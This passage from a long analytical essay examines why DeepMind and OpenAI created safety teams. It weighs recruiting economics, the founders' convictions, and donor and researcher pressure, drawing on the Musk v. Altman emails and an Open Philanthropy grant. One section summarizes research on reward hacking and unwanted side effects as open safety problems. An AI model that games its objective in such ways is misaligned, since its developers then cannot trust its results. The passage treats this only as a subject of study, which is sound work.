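| Two safety researchers instead of five | 8 | $100,000 | 0 | – | $0.8m | $0.8m | Breaks even |

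One star is worth as much here as ten colleagues who each take a large pay cut. The starting case also assumes a generous 25% pay cut ($100,000 on a $400,000 salary), compared with 4% to 13% in Sweden. With a 5% cut, the lab would need 100 staff who cared, nearly twice as many as OpenAI employed in the summer of 2017. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone might give up far more than a Swede who likes clean industry, but it's risky to assume that dozens of people felt that way. Knowing how many did would require evidence about the researchers themselves, which wage studies don't provide.

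A safety team costing £2 million would have paid for itself if it had lowered DeepMind's 2016 staff costs by about 2%. OpenAI may have needed a cause more, but DeepMind could spread the cost of a team over many more people.

In a similar calculation for their data-entry company, Hedblom and colleagues estimated that a $1 million yearly social responsibility program would pay for itself at 411 or more workers, just by attracting better ones. Without the savings from having fewer people double-check each answer, it would take 766 workers. So a small employer may do better to skip the program even where an experiment shows a clear benefit.

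OpenAI's best hope of breaking even on a safety team was probably a few extra hires with a very large v (their value to OpenAI minus their pay), but competition limits v. Suppose a researcher is worth $1 million a year to every lab, and rivals have already bid their pay up to $1 million. If they join OpenAI for $900,000 because it has a safety team, v is only $100,000, the same as the discount they accepted. For v to be much larger, the researcher has to be worth more to OpenAI than to anyone else. This could happen if their arrival persuades others to come, or if their skills fill a gap that would otherwise hold up everyone's work.

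A lab can also easily give its safety team too much credit. A researcher might accept $100,000 less for OpenAI's mission and nonprofit structure, and $110,000 less once it also has a safety team. In that case d is $10,000, because the lab would have saved the other $100,000 anyway. Similarly, h excludes anyone who would have joined for the mission without the team, and the lab has to subtract anyone the team put off. But useful research, such as the work on learning from human feedback, lowers the team's real cost.

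### Why a promise might not be enough

A lab that only wanted recruits would start by announcing a commitment to safety rather than paying for a team, but a lab that doesn't care about safety can make the same announcement. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer who can't commit to a mission in advance picks the one it prefers after the worker has joined. A worker who expects this has no reason to accept less pay. Besley and Ghatak suggest that an employer might commit itself by becoming a nonprofit or by giving workers a say in the mission. They warn that "mission drift" makes it harder to recruit people who care about the mission and discourages those who have already joined.

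Burbano's Elance experiment suggests otherwise. Bidders asked for less pay even though the start-up offered only a statement of good intentions, which they had no way to check. But they were bidding for a small job, so they had little to lose if they were wrong about the company. A researcher giving up $100,000 a year has a good reason to investigate, and probably knows someone at the lab. In Sweden, Krueger and colleagues found that firms paid more in years when bad news damaged their reputation on environmental, social or governance matters.

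A funded safety team is harder to fake than a stated commitment to safety. The lab has to pay for the team every year, and outsiders can read what it publishes. If management ignores the team's members, they can tell their friends or quit. Letting them choose their own research gives them a say in the mission and strengthens the commitment, because the lab can't then quietly move them to capabilities work.

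Even so, having a safety team doesn't prove that a lab is sincere. Suppose a team costs $2 million, and a sincere lab values its research at $1 million for its own sake, while an indifferent lab values it at nothing. If the team brings $1.5 million in hiring benefits, only the sincere lab will fund it, so researchers can take the team as a sign of good faith. If it brings $2.5 million, both labs will fund it, and researchers can't tell from the team which kind of lab they are joining. The strong form of the recruiting explanation describes the second case, where the hiring benefits alone justify the expense. Some researchers wouldn't mind, because they want the work done whatever the motive, but others would want to know whether the lab will keep funding the team once hiring gets easier.

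A token team might be enough to attract candidates who only want to know that somebody at the lab is thinking about safety, or who can't see from outside how little the team does. It's less likely to work on people who know the field well. They would ask how much computing power the team gets, whether it can publish what it likes and whether anyone has ever changed a plan because of its results, and the field is small enough that they could ask the team directly. They are also the candidates most likely to accept a big pay cut for the sake of safety, so a lab that skimped on the team could lose the people whose lower salaries were supposed to pay for it.

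## Two rival views: founders' conviction, and pressure from researchers and donors

The conviction explanation is that DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders who thought AGI might kill everyone, and who would have wanted safety research even if it saved the lab nothing in pay. Some of the best evidence for this is that Shane Legg and Sam Altman both warned publicly about advanced AI before co-founding DeepMind and OpenAI, respectively.

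### Legg's warnings

On Halloween 2009, about a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reports that the final slide was headed "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario."

The same year, Legg wrote a blog post about how to fund safe AGI. He was arguing with the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of AI. As he understood its position, AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could make it safe. Legg thought that relying on a single project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organization that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that stalled. Meanwhile, the organization would develop general ideas about safety,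 and when a team began making serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

Someone with this plan would run a lab rather like early DeepMind, with a lot of capabilities research, a little safety research and the intention of doing more safety work later. So the small scale of DeepMind's early safety work doesn't count against Legg's sincerity.

In 2011, soon after DeepMind's founding, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century," with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and 50% by 2028, barring a global catastrophe. Someone who believed those odds had a reason to start safety research long before there was a product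 to sell. But Legg also saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a machine safe without some idea of how it would work.

These views probably didn't help Legg with most AI researchers. He expected the serious study of AGI risks to stay on the fringe until people took the prospect of human-level AI within their lifetimes more seriously. As late as 2014, when the press reported that Google had promised DeepMind an ethics board, one machine learning researcher told the news site Re/code that it smacked of "self-aggrandizement."

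Warnings about AGI might have pleased a smaller audience of AGI enthusiasts, some of them rich. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, describes how Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get into the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, to meet its funder, Peter Thiel. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. But Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, so warnings about AGI would have been an odd way to attract him. And someone trying to flatter the Singularity Institute's circle wouldn't have told it that its plan was bound to fail.

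This evidence is weakest on timing. Legg was worried in both 2009 and 2011, but the first sign of a safety group at DeepMind dates from 2016, and a steady belief can't by itself explain the delay. Legg's plan may explain it, since he meant to step up safety work once a team made serious progress, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. But OpenAI's arrival as a competitor three months earlier would fit the dates just as well.

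### The terms of the sale to Google

Hassabis didn't need to sell DeepMind, according to Hodson. The company had plenty of cash, and he had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. The contract gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of the core technology if DeepMind ever built AGI. One source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days."

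Most of this rests on one person's account of the deal. If that account is accurate, the founders used bargaining power to get this contract when they could have used it to get a higher price, which makes the contract better evidence of conviction than any interview. But the contract also served their own interests. Hodson writes that Hassabis had tried to protect DeepMind's independence from the start, and founders who only wanted to keep control of their invention would have asked for much the same terms. The contract also settled who would control a finished AGI, which is a different matter from paying people to research its dangers.

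Many DeepMind employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Hodson argues that Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than see them go to Facebook or Apple. So the founders may have asked for the safety terms because they believed in them, while Google may have agreed in order to recruit DeepMind's staff.

In 2021 The Verge, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the board's exact nature and membership had always been unclear, and that a separate board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. This is weak evidence of what the founders wanted in 2013, since Google was the party with a reason to weaken the arrangement.

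### Altman's essays on machine intelligence

In a 2015 blog post, *Technology predictions*, Altman collected some of history's worst forecasts, including one by Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The last entry was "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous," which Altman credited to "many otherwise smart people" of 2015.

Altman had just published a two-part essay that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He considered an engineered virus a more certain danger, but one unlikely to kill everyone. A machine might get rid of us to take resources we were using, he wrote, with no more ill will than we feel towards bacteria when we wash our hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

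In the second part, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of their code. He wasn't very optimistic that these rules would prevent anything except accidental errors. He also asked for lots of research funding for groups that complied, "especially for groups doing safety research."

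In one passage, Altman, who would co-chair OpenAI by the end of the year, came close to arguing for a safety team. He wrote that the safeguards would take a huge amount of technical research, that people should start on it immediately, and that it was "almost entirely separate" from the work then being done to make machines more capable.

Altman risked little more than ridicule by publishing his blog posts, but he had no AI lab to recruit for when he wrote them, unless he was already planning one. He also took the same position in private. By June 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he was telling Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the lab they were discussing.

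However, a belief that AI is dangerous doesn't have to lead to a safety team. At OpenAI's launch that December, Altman and Musk talked mostly about spreading AI widely so that nobody could monopolize it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay published six days later, attacked this idea with a parable about a cheap nuclear device that would blow up half the planet if its builder made any mistake. The world's elites, pleased that no country can now monopolize atomic weapons, send instructions to every household, and within a week mistakes have destroyed both halves of the planet. The worry was that openness, OpenAI's remedy for dangerous AI, would increase the danger. Altman's conviction explains why he wanted to do something about AI risk, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI ended up with people working on alignment, when its founders had first proposed openness.

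### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI had employed a safety team for at least several months when it published its Charter in 2018, so the Charter is evidence only of what its leaders believed after the team was formed. In it, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

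The Charter also gave a reason for people who feared AGI to spend most of their money on capabilities research. It argued that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient."

The expected sacrifice from a conditional promise is roughly the chance that the condition comes true multiplied by what the promise would then require. OpenAI would have had to give up an enormous amount, but in 2018 few people thought anyone was two years from AGI. OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and it left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements." The main immediate drawback may have been a weaker pitch to researchers, since anyone who dreamed of building AGI at OpenAI now knew they might end up helping somebody else do it.

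OpenAI continued to benefit somewhat from the promise. Years later, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way it had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles had dropped the clause. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" which "makes people do crazy things," and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. This view is much closer to what he and Musk said at the 2015 launch than to the Charter.

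Cheap promises prove little, so the evidence is only as good as its price:

| Evidence | Year | What it cost | What else it could have been for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's warnings | 2009–2011 | Some credibility with mainstream researchers | Goodwill among AGI enthusiasts |
| DeepMind's sale terms | Before the 2014 sale | Bargaining power, and perhaps a higher price | Keeping the founders in control |
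| Altman's essays | 2015 | Some ridicule | A reputation for foresight |
| OpenAI's Charter promise | 2018 | Almost nothing unless a rival came close to AGI | Trust from staff and donors |

The sale terms required the most sacrifice and the Charter promise the least. Legg's warnings also required little sacrifice, but he had the least to gain from them, and he gave them too early to have been competing with OpenAI for hires. It's hard to believe either man made up his fears to attract staff.

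### Sincere founders still have to hire

A founder can believe in a cause and also notice that it attracts people, so conviction doesn't refute the recruiting explanation. Altman thought about both. In startup advice he posted shortly before the essays on machine intelligence, he wrote that a company eventually has to become a mission that everyone is exceptionally dedicated to, and that however much time founders spend on hiring, "it's probably not enough." Sincerity also makes the recruiting pitch more effective, because researchers who are worried about AI are harder to fool than most people.

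Proof that the founders were sincere therefore doesn't refute the strong form of the recruiting explanation. Refuting it would require showing that they would have set up the teams even if doing so hadn't helped them hire. That seems quite likely for OpenAI. At the invented cost of $400,000 per safety researcher used earlier, its two-person team cost $0.8 million a year, and its donors had pledged $1 billion. Someone who really saw AI as the greatest threat to humanity would hardly need another reason to spend that much. But a founder without that fear who expected the team to attract one brilliant engineer would also have paid for it. At that price, either motive is enough by itself, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

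Altman wrote in early 2015 that safety research should start immediately. But OpenAI promised no safety team in its launch announcement that December, and Dario Amodei, who would lead one, didn't arrive until July 2016. Something other than conviction seems to have determined when the work began, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of someone who wanted to do it.

### Researchers with their own agenda

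Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder Open Philanthropy, both commented on Altman's case for safety research before OpenAI existed. At the end of the second essay, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky and "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Amodei would later lead OpenAI's safety team, and Karnofsky would arrange Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The thanks don't show who persuaded whom, and Altman called Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. But the two men's early involvement makes it harder to separate the founders' conviction from the researchers' influence.

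The researchers also decided what safety research would consist of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors at four institutions, so it is hard to read as an advertisement for any one institution.

Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this led to speculation that lacked precision, and that nobody needed extreme scenarios to see the problem. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today," and they sorted them by what had gone wrong:

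- The designer wrote down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking.
- The designer knows the right objective but can't afford to check it often.
- The objective is right, but the system learns from poor data or does damage while it explores.

They expected all of this to matter more as agents learned by trial and error, worked in more complex environments and acted with less human control.

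Their treatment of side effects illustrates the work. Nobody can list everything a robot might break while moving a box, so its designer might penalize change in general. The simplest version measures the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the world's current state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. But the robot would then try to stop all change, including changes made by other people. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which the robot does nothing. Doing nothing can also cause harm, though, for example if the robot is holding something heavy.

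Another idea was to penalize an agent's influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. This also fails, because a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, since the agent can either press it or not, while the agent gets the maximum score if a bystander writes down everything it does.

None of these proposals worked well enough to use, but each suggested an experiment. A lab manager could learn what a safety researcher might do all day much more easily from the paper than from Legg's slides or Altman's essays. A year later, two of the six, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI's entire safety team. Their best-known early project, on learning from human feedback, addressed the paper's problem of objectives that take a lot of effort to check.

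This is good evidence that researchers brought the agenda with them, but it doesn't show that they had to push for it. OpenAI's leaders may have been looking for people with this agenda, or they may have wanted Amodei for his general ability and let him choose his subject. The paper can't show why he and Christiano came, which is a question about their own careers.

### Career advice for worried people

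The effective altruism movement supplied labs with such researchers. One of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

The advice rests partly on arithmetic. *Gods and Demons* describes a 2013 paper in which MacAskill compared working for a charity with earning a lot of money and giving it away. The rich donor might pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined, and so do 20 times as much good. Half of what the donor would have achieved as a charity worker would have happened anyway, because somebody else would have taken the job, so the ratio doubles to 40. The numbers were arbitrary, but the method was to ask how much good would not have happened without a person. Effective altruists also look for problems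 that are large, tractable and unfairly neglected.

By this reasoning, a job on a safety team in 2017 looked very attractive. There were hardly any such jobs, few people wanted them, and a third person would make OpenAI's team 50% larger. That July, Amodei, who ran the team, told an audience interested in changing careers about it when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast.

The advice better explains how safety teams grew than how they began. OpenAI already had its team when the interview came out. *Gods and Demons* has the clearest account of people on online forums urging others towards particular labs, and that account concerns 2021 and 2022. But a charity that sends worried people to labs with safety teams is in effect doing some of those labs' recruiting for free, which makes having a team more valuable to an employer. In that respect, the researcher-and-donor explanation supports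 the weak form of the recruiting explanation rather than competing with it.

### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy, which mainly gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had been moving towards AI for some time. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He was especially interested in "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

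OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with its own proposal, and in March 2017 it announced a general support grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week, and expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done," for more analysis of future policy problems, and for good basic research.

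Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to come from the partnership rather than the money, and said that the case for the grant depended on this. It wanted to be close to a lab outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

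The funder also hoped that a close relationship with such a lab would make safety research more respectable and lead to "improved career options for leading thinkers" who wanted to do it. It was using a famous lab to attract talented people to safety, whereas the recruiting explanation says that labs used safety to attract talented people to AI.

The grant page described Amodei and Christiano as OpenAI researchers. It disclosed that both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both men were therefore at OpenAI by March, three months before it mentioned a safety team in public. That July, the two of them made up the team.

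The household's importance is easy to overstate. Open Philanthropy said it had also consulted other AI labs and safety organizations, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. But because of these ties, the researchers who wanted safety work done at OpenAI and the donor who wanted to pay for it were hardly separate sources of pressure. "Pressure" may also be the wrong word, since OpenAI had approached the donor itself. By the time it asked for safety money, it must have had some intention of doing safety research, or at least of saying it would.

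### A team that attracts money

The grant adds a term to the earlier calculation of when a safety team pays for itself. With donors included, the condition becomes

n·d + h·v + g > C

where g is the yearly donations that the lab would not have received without the team. As before, n·d is what staff give up in pay because of the team, h·v is the value of the extra people who join, and C is what the team costs.

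If OpenAI received the grant in equal annual payments, each $10 million payment would have been about 30% of its donations in 2017 and 20% in 2018. At a hypothetical cost of $0.8 million a year, the two-person team would have covered its cost if only 8% of the grant depended on it, even if it never helped to hire anyone. For a small nonprofit, donations may have been a better commercial reason to have a safety team than recruitment.

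It is hard to say how much of the grant depended on the safety team. None of Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing a lab required it to have one, and a funder that wanted to encourage alignment research might have been more interested in a lab that did too little of it. But OpenAI had asked for safety money, and it could expect questions if it then did no safety research. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper review after three years, when it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. That gave OpenAI a reason to keep its team until at least 2020, regardless of the hiring market.

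Funding and recruitment were also hard to separate. Open Philanthropy wanted a lab that employed top researchers, so each good hire made OpenAI more attractive to the donor. Some effective altruists have since argued that the grant also helped OpenAI recruit, because it was an endorsement that encouraged others in the movement to take jobs there, and that the endorsement mattered more than the $30 million.

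Donor pressure can't fully explain why both labs had safety groups, because DeepMind had one even though it belonged to Google and didn't depend on donations.

### How to tell the explanations apart

It would be most useful to know who first proposed each team, and to whom. If the founders acted from conviction, one of them would have raised the idea before they had any particular candidate in mind. If the pressure came from researchers and donors, someone like Amodei or Karnofsky would have proposed the team and the founders would have agreed. The strong form of the recruiting explanation is true only if the founders agreed because they wanted a particular person, or because they expected the team to attract people who would never work on it.

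These last two explanations can both describe the same event. If Amodei said he would come only to work on safety, and OpenAI said yes, he brought the work in and OpenAI used it to recruit him. We could tell the explanations apart by how the lab treated people it had no other use for. A founder who cared about alignment would hire a good alignment theorist who was very bad at building AI systems, while one who cared only about hiring would turn that theorist down unless more useful people were likely to follow.

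Departures would also help distinguish the two views. If the founders' conviction kept a team going, the founders would rebuild it when its leader left or a grant ran out. If pressure from researchers and donors kept it going, the team would tend to shrink or leave with them. A team that existed for recruitment would be most at risk once good researchers were easy to find.

DeepMind's early reticence about its safety group is weak evidence for either view. Hodson reports that DeepMind controlled its publications tightly, partly because it didn't want to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. A lab with that worry might keep its safety group out of the press and still mention it to every candidate it interviewed.

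## What OpenAI's leaders wrote about hiring

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the private emails that he, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever exchanged as they set up and ran the lab. Hiring was one of their main subjects, and they wrote about it frankly, so the emails are a good place to look for evidence of whether they saw safety as a way to attract researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges the court documents by date, along with emails that OpenAI published in its own defence.

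### Safety in the first plans

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, and guessed that many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked.

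Altman's remark that safety should be "a first-class requirement" came a month later, in an email that also discussed recruiting. He mentioned safety as part of the lab's purpose. To attract the best people, he looked to Musk instead, asking him to drop in about once a month or at least support the lab in public, which would be "really helpful for recruiting."

That October, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a Safety Board, a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

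The contract clause is the closest the 2015 emails come to connecting safety with hiring, since every recruit would have seen it. It might have reassured a worried researcher, but Altman didn't give that as a reason, and it would have restricted researchers rather than rewarded them. If Altman included the safety rules to win anyone over, it was probably Musk, the donor he was writing to. Musk had answered the October proposal by saying that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

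Both rules gave a board power over what the lab released, but neither involved a safety team, so the lab would still have had nobody whose job was to find out how to make a system safe.

### A launch text for researchers

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement and said the main thing was that it appealed to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire." He hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and to make the conversation about humanity winning rather than any one company. Brockman may well have believed in neutrality, but he also told Musk that this approach was the best way to turn OpenAI into a leading research institution.

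Musk wanted one version of the announcement for the general public and a longer one for recruits. He also told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. When Brockman suggested the name "Cogito," Musk replied that most people wouldn't get the Latin, "but the ones we want to join will," according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

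Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a new opening for the release and wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He wasn't sure Brockman understood this. Altman replied with his own version. In both drafts, they promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, from a lab that didn't need to make money and would spread the technology widely. They admitted that the pay was low and hoped the best researchers would care more about the lab's goal and structure.

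Neither draft of the opening mentioned safety. Musk expected the opening to be the part everyone read, so he was relying on it to bring people in. Altman may have thought the drafts covered safety anyway, because in June he had described widely distributed AI as the version of the future "that seems the safest." But a researcher worried about accidents would have had to read past the opening to find the warning about AI "built or used incorrectly."

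### DeepMind's counteroffers

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He said DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a big machine learning conference. Altman asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought they were all motivated by the mission, but that a raise would help show them OpenAI would look after them.

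About an hour later, Altman reported that people felt great and were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk made a similar point in his welcome email to the team that afternoon, writing that OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned" but had right on its side. He said its most important consideration was recruiting the best people.

The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. For the eight people who received Musk's welcome email, the raises would total $0.8 million a year, the same as the hypothetical cost given earlier for a two-person safety team. So OpenAI's leaders were willing to spend that much to keep people, and they did it by raising salaries.

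The founders' recruits cared about doing the right thing, and a richer lab was trying to hire them away. If the founders had thought of safety research as a way to keep staff, this would have been a natural time to mention it. But an hour on launch day is too little time to design a research team, so the omission is only weak evidence against the strong form of the recruiting explanation. DeepMind also seems to have used money to compete for staff, although this comes from Altman's secondhand account of a competitor.

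### Openness "for recruitment purposes"

On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from someone who had seen them praising open-source AI in interviews. The sender called their approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to the Slate Star Codex essay with the parable about a cheap nuclear device. The first public copies hid the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

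Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff, in which an AI very rapidly becomes far more capable. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought it would therefore make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes," and Musk answered the message with "Yup."

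This is the clearest case in the emails of a founder treating one of OpenAI's public virtues as a hiring tool. Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing everything in the meantime, and he expected the policy to end. But he was writing about openness, which conflicted with safety in this exchange. Hassabis had objected to it on safety grounds, and Sutskever accepted much of his reasoning but kept the policy because it attracted researchers. He may have thought the danger was negligible in 2016, when nobody was close to AGI.

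That March, a fact checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed answering that OpenAI would always do whatever most benefited the world, which in the short term meant giving its research away. He didn't mention hiring, and Musk approved the answer. OpenAI's leaders could have a recruiting reason for a policy and leave it out when they explained the policy in public, so their public silence about safety as a recruiting tool proves very little. It means more that they didn't mention it in private either, because Sutskever was willing to write down a recruiting motive there when he had one.

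Hassabis also had a stake in the argument, since OpenAI's openness helped it compete with him for researchers. But he objected in a private email, which could not impress recruits or the public, so the objection is some evidence that he took the danger seriously.

### What the first researchers gave up

In February 2016 Altman warned Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted, partly because of "the salaries in the field," The Verge reports. On 21 February Brockman sent them a list of what OpenAI was offering and what competitors were paying. He singled out two members of the founding team, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and two candidates, Ian Goodfellow of Google and Andrew Tulloch of Facebook.

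| Researcher | Competitor's yearly pay or offer | OpenAI's yearly offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | DeepMind: $250,000, perhaps $300,000 with bargaining | $275,000 plus stock | About zero |
| Zaremba | Facebook: about $1.25 million, offered verbally | $275,000 plus stock | $975,000 |
| Goodfellow | Google: $765,000, including $600,000 in stock | $275,000 plus stock | $490,000 |
| Tulloch | Facebook: $800,000, much of it in stock | $300,000, including a $125,000 bonus | $500,000 |

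The gaps don't include the founding team's stock in Y Combinator, which was hard to value because nobody could sell it for about eight years. Brockman treated 0.12% as equal to a $125,000 bonus. At that rate, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 a year, which would reduce Zaremba's gap to around $715,000 and Goodfellow's to $230,000, and leave Schulman well ahead.

The offers also weren't final. Brockman expected Google to fight for Goodfellow and asked whether OpenAI should match it. He also wondered whether to hold firm with Tulloch and tell him to join only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut." A lab that holds firm uses low pay to screen out people who don't care about its mission, much as Besley and Ghatak's model would suggest. Musk replied, "Let's go higher," because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind."

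OpenAI did go higher. Siviq lists reported 2016 pay of $819,862 for Goodfellow and $1,912,282 for Sutskever. Goodfellow's base pay was $208,243, about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year, and nearly all the rest was paid on top of that salary. He was still interviewing in late February, so he earned more in part of a year at OpenAI than Google had been paying him for a full year. That eliminated the $490,000 sacrifice shown in the table, at least for that year.

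Altman testified in 2026 that he donated $3.75 million to OpenAI at the start and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Employees who received this equity gave up less to work at OpenAI than their salaries suggest.

Early staff probably gave up between nothing and almost $1 million a year. The upper figure is the least certain because Facebook never put Zaremba's offer in writing. Brockman chose these examples because they were striking or urgent, so they aren't a representative sample of the staff.

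The founding team can't have accepted any of this pay cut in order to work at a lab with a safety team. They signed up in 2015, months before Amodei arrived, and Altman's plans at the time included no such team. In the break-even condition from earlier, the safety team's contribution to their discount was therefore zero when they joined. The founders' concern about AGI may have persuaded some of them to accept less, but so may the nonprofit structure, the freedom to publish, their future colleagues or the chance to start something new. Brockman testified that Musk's involvement attracted some candidates and put others off, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a day-by-day account of the 2026 trial. The only personal motives Brockman recorded in the February email were Goodfellow's, who wasn't mainly concerned with money but wanted to be able to buy a house.

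### Two years of updates

OpenAI formed its safety team over the following months, but its leaders hardly mentioned the team in the emails to Musk that later became public. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of fortnightly updates, covering computers, video games, robotics and agents that learn by competing with one another. The next day OpenAI announced its work on learning from human feedback, which it credited to its safety team. The update didn't mention this work, unless it was one of the "few more cool smaller projects" at the end.

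A month later Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI." It had to produce the best results each year, buy far more computer chips, secure better hardware than anyone else and grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. He thought the lab was short of smart people to try out ideas. He urgently wanted to hire, but he didn't connect hiring with the safety team OpenAI already had to show candidates.

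This omission also fits poorly with the conviction explanation. A founder who thought AGI might kill everyone would probably have told his main donor how the safety work was going. Sutskever did report progress against adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier), but as one of several technical results. But Musk was interested in beating Google, so Sutskever would naturally have emphasized whatever helped with that.

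Other writing by OpenAI's leaders suggests that their concern about safety was sincere. In September 2017, during a bitter negotiation over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of money had clouded their judgment. They compared their mistake to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They made the comparison in passing, in a private argument about something else, so they had little reason to fake concern about safety.

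Altman mentioned the safety team in an email to Musk on 21 January 2018. OpenAI was considering raising money through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman wrote that some of the safety team had a lot of concerns about this and that he planned to ask the whole staff, because it was important to get their support. OpenAI soon dropped the idea, which Musk also opposed. Altman evidently took the team's objections seriously by then, but this doesn't establish whether OpenAI had formed the team to help recruit researchers.

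### The "moral high ground"

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that night with a plan to expand from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. His email, which OpenAI (2024) published with parts blacked out, includes a section headed "Moral high ground" that begins by calling this "our biggest tool." To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to do four things:

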